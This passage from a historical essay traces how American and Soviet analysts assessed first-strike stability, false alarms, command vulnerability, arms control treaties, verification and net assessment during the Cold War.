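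The index also depends on accuracy. In Canavan's model, it rises to about one for three-warhead missiles if each warhead's chance of destroying its target falls to 40%, and drops to about 0.25 if that chance is close to 100%.

### Why smaller forces can be less stable

Schelling warned in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, that cutting both forces equally could make a first strike more tempting. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one.

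| Missiles the defender starts with | Attacking missiles needed to cut them to 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 2,400 |

If both sides have 800 missiles, the attacker has only a third of what it needs, but if a treaty cuts both sides to 200, it has enough. Victory would not be easy, because the attacker would use up its whole force, but the defender would have lost its margin of safety.

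Real forces mixed vulnerable weapons with protected ones, so it mattered which weapons a treaty removed. Kent found that cutting the number of submarines without keeping a larger share of them at sea would remove some of the weapons most likely to survive an attack. A ban on mobile land-based missiles would have a similar effect. Larger forces did not necessarily increase the pressure to strike first, if each side kept enough weapons the other could not target.

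Kent's group also concluded, though it chose not to emphasize this, that cheating on a treaty could make a first strike less attractive if each side knew the other had hidden extra missiles but didn't know where they were. Wohlstetter had warned that if a treaty left only small, vulnerable forces, a country that hid even a few weapons could gain an overwhelming advantage. Both may be right, because Kent assumed that both sides had hidden missiles and that each knew the other had done so.

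Kent used the same approach to test President Reagan's missile defence programme. In one hypothetical case, each side could stop 3,800 warheads. If the United States struck first, 3,200 Soviet warheads would still get through in retaliation. If the Soviet Union struck first, only 3,800 American warheads would be left to retaliate, and the Soviet defences could stop them all. Soviet leaders could therefore protect their country from missiles only by attacking first. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that competing to deploy nationwide defences would generally reduce stability, though small defences against accidental launches or third countries might not. Very strong defences on both sides could be stable, but the two countries would have to pass through a dangerous intermediate stage first. Kent recalled showing a chart of this to an official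 of the missile defence programme, who pointed to the most unstable part and said that was where they wanted to be.

Kent and his colleagues judged the forces of the late 1980s fairly stable, because each side would keep enough weapons to do enormous damage after being attacked. But Kent acknowledged that first-strike stability conflicted with damage limitation and with the threat of nuclear war that was meant to protect Europe.

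### The weights and the missing panic

The index depends on the definition of cost, which includes a weight for damage to the other side. Nobody can observe this weight. In Canavan's first case it hardly matters, and the index stays at about 0.6 whether the weight is zero or one. With smaller forces, the weight can determine whether a cut looks helpful or harmful. If both sides cut their three-warhead missiles from 1,000 to 100 and still aim 70% at silos, the index rises from 0.61 to 0.89 with a weight of 0.5, but falls from 0.60 to 0.50 with a weight of zero.

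The rise to 0.89 could also mislead. The cut lowers the retaliatory damage an attacker should expect from 35% to about 4%. A leader would have less reason to attack for fear of going second, but also less reason to fear starting a war. Canavan noted that American analysts usually used the ratio of the two costs or the difference between them. Some Russian analysts looked only at the cost of going second, and their results could differ greatly from the American ones.

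Kent intended the index to cover only first-strike stability, which concerned the weapons. He distinguished this from crisis stability, which also included stress, bad information and misread intentions. He thought only first-strike stability could be measured.

His RAND colleague Paul Davis argued that analysts gave such calculations too much weight. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he began with short stories about how a leader might come to order an attack. He compared them with psychological research on errors of judgement, then organized the possible lines of reasoning into a fault tree, a diagram that traces an outcome back to its causes. Most of these lines of reasoning involved desperation or fatalism. A leader might decide that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy would almost certainly strike first. Under stress,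 the same leader might ignore unlikely but disastrous outcomes, or reject an option because of its worst case.

Davis was somewhat optimistic, because political leaders are rarely too impressed by technical calculations and usually value their country's survival above any military gain. But stress could change how they behaved, or they might pass decisions to commanders with narrower goals. He wanted leaders to practise such decisions in war games, and advisers to prepare information that would counter dangerous ideas as they arose. Nobody could test his models against real nuclear decisions, so he could use them to identify possible failures but not to estimate how likely each was.

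One of Kent's more surprising recommendations was to send submarines to sea and put bombers on alert early in a crisis. He argued that this would reduce the incentive to strike first, because more weapons would survive. On his assumptions that is correct. But Schelling had warned that false alarms and misunderstandings were more likely during an extraordinary alert, and that neither side might dare to relax first. An alert would make war less likely only if the reduced incentive to strike outweighed these dangers, and the index measured only the incentive.

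### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning systems produced a series of false alarms in these years. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites and radars and passed it to other command posts. When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call. A more serious "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers, and a "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 lower-level calls about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four alarms led to threat assessment conferences, and none led to a missile attack conference.

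The first of these four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, got a call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

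On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack from a test appeared on NORAD's live displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in an account attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the warning false in less than six. Satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. No nuclear forces went on higher alert, and Brown found the episode largely reassuring. A later posting by the National Security Archive is hard to reconcile with his account. It says that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack was under way.

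The third alarm, in March 1980, followed a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, one of which seemed at first to be on a threatening path. The fourth came early on 3 June, when displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty computer chip was putting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Displays at different command posts showed different numbers, and no sensor had detected a launch, so officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned and crews started their engines again.

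Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The evidence supports them, since people checked the computer's message against independent sensors, and starting a bomber's engines did not commit it to an attack. But the senators also noticed confusion after officers had identified the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with false data.

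The alarms also came in peacetime. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have gone further if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. By the method used earlier for accidents, four alarms that ended safely show with 95% confidence only that the chance of such an alarm leading to war was at most 53%, though the true chance was surely far lower.

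After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether American alert measures might trigger Soviet ones, a Pentagon official would not rule it out. The index could not reflect these dangers. It would hardly have moved, because both countries had nearly the same weapons before, during and after each alarm.

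### An attack on the chain of command

The whole American force depended on the president and a small number of headquarters and communication links. If an enemy destroyed them, thousands of weapons might survive with no one able to order their use. Wohlstetter had included this problem among his six hurdles, but most calculations of the balance assumed that surviving weapons would receive their orders.

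If orders reach only half the surviving missiles in the worked example, the index for single-warhead missiles falls from 1.09 to 0.68, even though the attacker has destroyed no more of them. A force that gave the attacker no advantage now gives almost as much advantage as the three-warhead force did. The calculation leaves out the warheads used against headquarters, but there might not be many.

John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, argued in a 1981 article, *Nuclear Decapitation*, that fewer than 100 well-aimed weapons, out of the several thousand the Soviet Union had, could wreck central control of the American force. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, developed the case in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), arguing that experts had concentrated on whether weapons would survive an attack and neglected whether command would, although command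 had been the weaker part for decades. The physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, examined the problem in *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987), which he edited with Steinbruner and Charles Zraket.

Official studies had found similar weaknesses. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff history, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 1978 that a president in Washington during an attack could stay and command the forces until killed, or try to escape, "but not both". Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts shortly after launch, leaving the country dependent on aircraft that got away in time.

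A vulnerable command system creates pressure on both sides. The enemy may hope that a small attack on it will prevent an organized reply, and its owner may feel compelled to launch while orders can still get through. Davis added that plans to attack the other side's leaders made a first strike more tempting, since such attacks were more likely to work before those leaders had taken shelter. Blair thought that American planners weakened the older safeguard of waiting for firm proof when they made launching under attack a regular option in the late 1970s.

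It is less clear that an attack on the command system would have worked. An attacker could not know which aircraft, submarines or local commanders would still be able to act, so a leader who ordered the attack would have risked their country's survival. That uncertainty probably discouraged a deliberate attack, but it would have been much less reassuring to a leader who already believed that war had begun.

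Soviet leaders also feared that American missiles would kill them before they could respond, which contributed to the war scare of 1983. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would send firing orders to the missiles. Leaders who trusted the system had less need to launch on an uncertain warning. But Perimeter also gave a few officers, who might be cut off from everyone else, the power to start a full nuclear attack.

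## What did the assessments contribute to arms control and shared safety?

The United States could improve its own bombs, warning systems and command posts, but much of the danger of an unintended war lay in the Soviet Union, and only Soviet leaders could reduce it. In the summer of 1960, a group of American scholars met near Boston to consider what the two countries might do together about such dangers. Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed the discussions into a book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

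Schelling and Halperin argued that nuclear enemies share some interests. Neither wants a war that starts by accident or out of fear that the other is about to attack. Both would like any war to stay limited, and to spend less on preparing for one. They used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that serves these aims. Such cooperation need not reduce the number of weapons, and might even increase it if each side replaced exposed bombers with more numerous, well-protected missiles.

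Arms control need not involve a treaty. A government could make its own weapons safer without asking for anything in return, or hold back from some activity for as long as its rival did. Such informal restraint was quick to arrange but easy to abandon. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on roughly those terms in 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes this moratorium among the failures.

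Analysts could now ask of any proposed agreement whether it would leave each side's forces safer from attack. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force officer on a fellowship at Harvard, did this in the early 1960s for a plan that two professors had drawn up for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Each country would keep its mobile missiles inside an area of 2,500 square kilometres, which would make them easier to count. Kent's RAND memoir gives the calculation. Each attacking missile would destroy everything within 3.5 square kilometres, so

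share surviving = e^(−3.5 × attacking missiles ÷ area)

If each side had 700 missiles and one attacked with all of its own, about 263 (37.5%) of the other's would survive. Kent assumed that each government wanted 300 to survive. No equal number of missiles would achieve this for both, because adding missiles to both sides would also make the attack bigger. In a larger area of 3,000 square kilometres, however, 309 of the 700 would survive. The smaller area suited the inspectors but would have given each side a reason to fear a first strike.

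### The conference on surprise attack

The two governments had already tried to negotiate about surprise attack. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air, and Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later. In 1957, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an advisory panel warned Eisenhower that the danger of misjudging whether an attack was under way needed urgent study. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) then prepared an analysis for talks between American and Soviet experts, and called the talks "discussions not negotiations".

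Experts from five Western and five Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva on 10 November 1958. The Western experts wanted to discuss how each side could watch the other's missiles, bombers and submarines. The Soviet side was more concerned with armies in Europe and proposed aerial photography and observation posts near the border between the blocs, tied to cuts in forces there. Soviet officials regarded monitoring without disarmament as "tantamount to espionage", in the words of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The conference ended in December without an agreement.

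Some Americans had become uneasy about their own proposals. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had chaired the preparatory study, told Eisenhower that inspection would reveal where American forces were and how ready and well protected they were, and that the Soviet Union would gain a great advantage if the system then failed to give warning. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records his objection, which came up again in most later schemes for monitoring or sharing technology.

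Satellites partly solved the problem of verification, because they could count missile silos without inspectors on the ground and without either government handing over a map of its weak points. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, traces the first efforts to explore checking an agreement by photography and radar from orbit to the discussions that followed the Soviet proposal.

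### Messages, accidents and ships

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be deciphered. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It used teleprinters because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

Leaders first relied on the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to avoid a misunderstanding, explaining that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Two days later Premier Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

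The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. State Department records list it among the subjects Henry Kissinger discussed with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971, each government promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against such a launch. Each also promised to tell the other immediately if a risk of nuclear war could arise from an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear explosion, or from unidentified objects on its warning screens. Both agreed to give notice of missile tests that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country.

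Notices of missile tests became routine, and a 1988 agreement extended them to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles. There is little public evidence that either side ever sent an emergency notice. The promise about safeguards was also vague, because each country chose its own safeguards and neither could inspect the other's.

At sea, the danger came from American and Soviet crews who harassed each other by cutting across ships' paths and flying low over their decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 forbade mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. It also required captains to signal their intentions and the navies to meet every year to review complaints. The agreement set no fixed minimum distances between ships, which the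 Soviet side wanted but the US Navy refused, and it did not cover submerged submarines.

American naval officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after the agreement. The annual meetings continued even after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. But the agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. The agreement probably worked as well as it did because neither navy had to give up a ship or a mission, and officers on both sides wanted to avoid collisions.

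John Warner signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as Secretary of the Navy. In the early 1980s, as senators, he and Sam Nunn worried that a terrorist bomb or a third country's weapon might set off a war between the superpowers. They proposed crisis centres where American and Soviet officers might work side by side. Reagan administration officials feared that a joint staff would leak intelligence or get in the way during a crisis, so the agreement of September 1987 created a separate Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with a direct link between them.

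The centres have mostly handled paperwork, including notices of missile launches and of inspections under later treaties. In October 2016 the Obama administration also used their link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The centres have played a much smaller role in emergencies than Nunn and Warner intended, but a link that staff use every day is more likely to work in a crisis.

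### Would cheating be seen in time?

None of these agreements limited the number of weapons. Limits would give each side a reason to cheat, so in July 1969 the Nixon administration set up a committee, the Verification Panel, to study whether the United States could detect cheating. Kissinger chaired the Panel, which included senior officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency. The State Department's *Preface* to its published SALT records reports that the Panel had met nearly fifty times by October 1972, and that by then it reviewed every technical aspect of the talks.

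Laurence Lynn, a member of Kissinger's staff, outlined the procedure for him in *First Meeting of Verification Committee* (1969). Intelligence experts would first establish only what the United States could observe under each possible agreement. The Pentagon, the State Department and the arms control agency would then judge whether that was adequate. Lynn wanted them to use the president's existing criteria for the size of American forces. As Rumsfeld later summarised them in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, these included an assured ability to retaliate, no encouragement to a Soviet first strike, and no large Soviet advantage in the damage each side could do to the other's cities and industry. Lynn also asked when the United States could reveal a violation without giving away how it had found out.

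In *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*, part of his foreign policy report to Congress in early 1971, Nixon explained that the Panel had also studied how the United States could respond to a violation and whether it could do so in time. A limit was safe enough if

time to notice + time to respond < time before the cheating matters

Suppose 300 hidden missiles would be enough to matter and a cheater could build 100 a year, reaching that total in three years. If satellites spotted the new silos within a year and the United States needered eighteen months to respond, it would have six months to spare. The figures are invented, but they show why the Panel needed to catch only the violations that were growing towards a dangerous size.

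Officials disagreed about how strict to be about cheating. *Verification Panel Meeting October 31 1969* (White House, 1969) records that Elliot Richardson of the State Department wanted the Panel to say which options were sensitive to cheating and how much the cheating would matter. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of Kissinger's staff, replied that an option sensitive to cheating was unacceptable even if it made strategic sense. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, thought the study overstated how much the United States could rely on its submarines to retaliate. The group accepted that the command system was vulnerable. No one could say when a violation would matter without estimating what would survive an attack, so the test for cheating had the same weaknesses as the older assessments.

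The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 fitted the test well. It allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two governments cut this to one site in 1974. A nationwide defence would need enormous radars, which took years to build and were easy to see from satellites, so the treaty restricted where each country could put them. Kent thought the treaty put into law his damage-limiting study's findings about the high cost of defence. But the American administration also had a political reason to sign. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, Congress would not have paid for the full defence system "under any circumstances".

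In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow it. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, calls the radar a clear-cut violation but says it would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. The Panel's test worked as it was supposed to in this case, because the satellites found the radar years before it was complete. The Soviet government later admitted the violation and stopped work.

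David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the State Department and the Senate, also describes a failure of detection by American intelligence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some Soviet-made SS-23s, a type covered by the treaty, and the United States learned for the first time that three Eastern European countries had such missiles. The 72 missiles were too few to affect the balance, so the treaty still passed the test of military significance.

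A judgement about cheating could also be political. In 1987 American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. The answer depended on how differently the rock at the American and Soviet test sites carried shock waves. President Reagan sided with the accusers, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990 after measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on the issue, believes the Reagan administration made the charge partly to resist pressure for a complete test ban.

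### Multiple warheads and START II

The Panel's test worked less well for multiple warheads, or MIRVs. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. The best chance of stopping MIRVs was to ban their flight tests before either country had perfected the weapons, but that required a clear definition of a forbidden test. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969), Richardson was displeased that a panel of experts could not define the part of the ban on releasing and manoeuvring several objects in space.

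In 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not tests, and refused inspection. The United States had already tested its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so each proposal suited the country that made it. There was no ban, and Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

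Analysts had been arguing that multiple warheads on missiles in silos gave an advantage to the side that shot first. START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, applied this argument more directly than any other treaty. It banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles but allowed them on submarine missiles, because submarines at sea were hard to attack. It also cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads. Inspectors now had access to missile sites, so the two governments could limit warheads as well as launchers.

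START II never took effect. The US Senate approved it in 1996, and the Russian parliament did so in 2000 on conditions that included the ABM Treaty staying in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The United States still reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, quotes the Obama administration's explanation that this would reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first". The reductions were the kind of unilateral arms control that Schelling and Halperin had described, but Russia kept multiple warheads on its land-based missiles and built new missiles that carry several.

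### Telling a rival about the locks

The Kennedy administration took another such step with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. He hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since a Soviet weapon without a lock was dangerous to Americans too.

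The objection was that a rival who understood the locks might learn how to defeat them or pick up other secrets of weapon design. McNaughton therefore explained what the locks did and why a country might want them, but not how to build one. Soviet engineers later fitted their own blocking devices to long-range missiles. It is unclear how much the American example influenced them, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control over their officers.

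*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when states give a rival this kind of help. Ding compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but helping with a complex system requires engineers from both countries to work together and share practical knowledge that is hard to write down, and they may reveal secrets in the process. Ding finds that this kind of help depends on trust between the two countries' technical experts.

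The American record with Russia fits his argument. In the 1990s, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other and worked together on guarding nuclear material. The United States also gave Russia armoured blankets and safer railway cars for moving warheads, without revealing anything about the design of American weapons. But Russia was no longer much of an enemy and badly needed money, so politics could explain the cooperation just as well as trust between scientists.

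The security objection can prevail, as it did when the Clinton administration declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two governments later cooperated on protecting nuclear material and opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a non-profit organization in Washington, reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

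Harold Agnew, who had helped introduce the locks, thought the secrecy was foolish. He told the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States should share them with any country that acquired nuclear weapons, since preventing unauthorized use mattered most. His argument is strong for sharing the idea of a lock and simple versions of it, but weaker for advanced locks built deep into a warhead, because explaining those would mean explaining much of the warhead.

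### What the treaties counted

Critics of arms control said that negotiators limited what they could count and let the competition continue. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, signed with the ABM Treaty in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that negotiators chose launchers because they could not verify warhead numbers without inspections, which Moscow refused. The Soviet Union had no missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) when it signed, but by 1983, according to Kent's figures, it had about 7,500 warheads on some 2,300 missiles.

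The American government had expected to go on competing too. Its briefing notes in 1972 said that the agreement was "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own", and listed MIRVs among the American programmes it did not affect. MIRVs were originally meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty kept those defences small, but the United States continued to deploy the warheads. In 1979, the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* argued that the agreements had also failed to curb the Soviet build-up.

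Kent had foreseen part of this problem. Under SALT, a huge Soviet SS-18 missile counted the same as a small American Minuteman, so a country that could not add missiles had a reason to build bigger ones. Kent proposed limiting the total volume of each side's missiles, which satellites could estimate from their height and width. Each government would do better with many small missiles than with a few large ones, because an attacker would have more targets to hit with the same total force.

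In the early 1970s Kent led a government group that compared four possible agreements that would each limit the number of missiles. Over the objections of most of the group, he added a statement that none of them was satisfactory. The White House buried the report. In 1983 President Reagan endorsed a version of Kent's idea, which counted an SS-18 as 20 units and a Minuteman II as 1.4. Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks over new American missiles in Europe, and no treaty adopted the idea.

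Negotiators had reasons besides verification for counting launchers. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, describes how Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement mainly as part of better relations with Moscow, whereas Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, wanted to limit the growth of nuclear forces. A witness in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* complained in 1972 that Washington had treated SALT as a scientific problem while Moscow treated it as a political one. Schelling came to share some of this criticism, arguing in a 1985 *Foreign Affairs* article that since 1972 negotiators had become preoccupied with numbers and had lost sight of whether the weapons made a first strike more tempting.

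Colin Gray, who had also attacked mutual vulnerability, went further in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that governments reach serious arms control agreements only when relations are good enough that they hardly need them. The deepest cuts support his argument, since they came after Gorbachev had begun to end the Cold War. The hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the ABM Treaty fit it less well, because rivals who remained hostile signed all three and found them useful for decades.

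Defenders of arms control reply that its theorists never promised to end the competition. James Acton similarly answers critics of strategic stability that its advocates saw fear of a first strike as only one possible cause of nuclear war. Counting launchers also had some value. SALT barred each government from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding launchers from them, which made another missile gap based on guesses about factories less likely. But it left the accuracy of Soviet missiles uncertain, and that uncertainty produced the "window of vulnerability" scare a few years later.

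It is hard to say how much safer all this made either country, and the American government barely tried to find out. In 1992 the Senate approved the first START treaty on condition that the president compare the military importance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance, under that treaty and four earlier ones. Hafemeister, who worked for the Senate committee that wrote the condition, harshly criticized the reply, which had eleven pages on violations and just over one on the net assessment. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads under the INF Treaty, but the reply's overall assessment of that treaty was one sentence saying it had strengthened Western security.

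## Did any one office weigh the balance and the shared danger together?

Three American bodies came close to studying the nuclear competition as a whole: the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment and, in a single review finished in 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Judging by the papers now public, the subcommittee and Marshall's office mostly asked how the United States would fare against the Soviet Union, and left weapon accidents, false alarms and treaties to others. The Board's review did connect the balance with the danger of an unintended war, but it came more than six years after the events it examined.

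### The subcommittee's last studies

In 1954 the subcommittee's forerunner imagined a war in which the Soviet Union struck the "first blow" because it expected an American attack. The staff used this fear to explain how the war began, then calculated the damage.

By 1963 the yearly reports were showing much the same devastation, and officials wanted help managing crises instead. That November the staff finished a study of how to end a nuclear war, which the National Security Archive describes as the government's first systematic work on the problem. The staff imagined an all-out Soviet attack, an American preemptive attack on Soviet forces, and a conventional war that turned nuclear in Europe or the Far East. They recommended better command and control, better planning and more discriminating weapons, all of which might also help contain a war that began by mistake. But in the preemptive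 case they assumed that American leaders knew for certain that a Soviet attack was coming, which ruled out a false alarm.

The last study, in 1964, was about a military crisis in Western Europe. James Goodby and other staff members interviewed American commanders there, including General William Quinn of the Seventh Army, who doubted that allied troops were in the right places to stop a Soviet attack. The study is still classified, and it may contain more about unintended escalation than the short public summary does.

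The briefing on this study angered McNamara, and the next day he proposed to President Johnson that the subcommittee be abolished. In his memorandum, he left out the disagreement, gave duplication with Pentagon offices as his only reason, and called the subcommittee's contribution "marginal". Goodby thought McNamara saw the subcommittee as a challenge to his authority because it gave military officers their own route to the White House. McNamara's complaint about duplication had some merit, but the timing of his proposal supports Goodby's explanation.

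### A national programme

Marshall tried to bring this kind of work back to the White House. On 1 August 1972 he proposed four studies comparing the cost and effectiveness of the American and Soviet military establishments. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to dividing the work among departments before anyone had agreed on a method. In October Kissinger accepted a smaller first step but wanted to wait until after the election, and nothing followed. Marshall's memoranda, in the file *Program for National Net Assessment* (Kissinger, 1973), show him losing patience, and in March 1973 he advised giving up unless the work could start within a couple of months. One of his options was a committee to define net assessment, which he called "a ploy to get the major players materially involved" and thought unlikely to produce much of value.

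Kissinger chose the committee and, in *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973), asked it to define the process, the range of topics and the methods. A few months later, his *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* set up a standing committee with members from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, under a chairman from the National Security Council staff. Neither the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency nor the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for warhead design, had a seat of its own.

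The group that planned the programme wanted the president or his national security adviser to choose the subjects, so either could have ordered a study of accidents or false alarms. But the topics in Marshall's memoranda were costs, capabilities and manpower. The arms control agency also compared forces. Its paper *Preparation of the U.S. Position on Strategic Arms Limitation Negotiations* was meant to evaluate the balance that each possible agreement would produce, how the Soviet Union might respond, and what the United States might do next. This work was close to a net assessment, but officials did it under another name and for a different purpose.

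Marshall moved to the Pentagon in October 1973. CNAS (2025) attributes his new office to an agreement between Kissinger and James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense. Marshall now worked for the defense secretary instead of the White House. The office's influence often depended on how well its director got on with the secretary (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025).

### How Marshall studied the Soviet Union

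Marshall had formed most of his ideas before he entered government, according to Schutte's *Casting Net Assessment* (2012), a biographical study based partly on interviews with him. At RAND, he and his colleague Joseph Loftus had traced Soviet military spending over many years. The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defence in the 1950s but built few long-range missiles, which made little sense if its leaders thought like Americans. Marshall and Loftus looked for an explanation in Soviet history and organizations. Germany had bombed Moscow after invading in 1941. Air defence had its own armed service with high standing, and the Ground Forces, which at first controlled the missiles, had little interest in attacking another continent.

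Balzer (2024), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, contrasts this approach with McNamara's. McNamara believed that each side built forces mainly in reaction to the other, so American restraint would encourage Soviet restraint. Marshall and Schlesinger thought that Soviet organizations were too slow and too attached to old habits to respond that way. They looked for lasting differences between the two countries, and for ways to profit when the Soviets made choices that hurt themselves, such as spending 15% of their military budget on air defence. Balzer favours this kind of competition. The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s supports him to the extent that it continued after the American one stopped.

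Little of the office's own work on the strategic nuclear balance is public, but Marshall explained part of his approach in a 1982 article in *Policy Sciences*. He argued that what deterred Soviet leaders depended on their own calculations, so Americans should try to reconstruct a Soviet assessment, with Soviet scenarios and measures of success, rather than just put different numbers into an American model. The office also sponsored a RAND programme, led by Paul Davis, in which computer models played the American and Soviet leaders in a war game. Such games could include command systems and leaders' beliefs, which most models of nuclear exchanges left out.

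This brought the office close to the causes of an unintended war, but its purpose was to help the United States compete. Knowing what Soviet leaders feared could help Americans deter or reassure them, and the two aims could conflict. By Balzer's figures, the Soviet government spent 1 to 2% of national output on underground command centres. American planners concluded that Soviet leaders cared above all about their own survival and control, and President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear war put more emphasis on attacking both. That October, Soviet military intelligence told its chief that the directive was meant to prepare American forces for a "sudden preemptive strike".

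### The KGB's index

The Soviet Union also tried to assess the balance and the danger of war together. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, started using a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model using intelligence sources. About 200 employees supplied data on 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and regarded anything below 40 as dangerous inferiority. The Soviet score in 1984 was 45.

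The model had the same weaknesses as the American indexes. It also had a worse one, which was that a weak Soviet economy would look like a growing risk of nuclear attack. This was because its designers chose factors that they thought had decided the Second World War and assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans and could not tell how far the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, relied on the monthly results.

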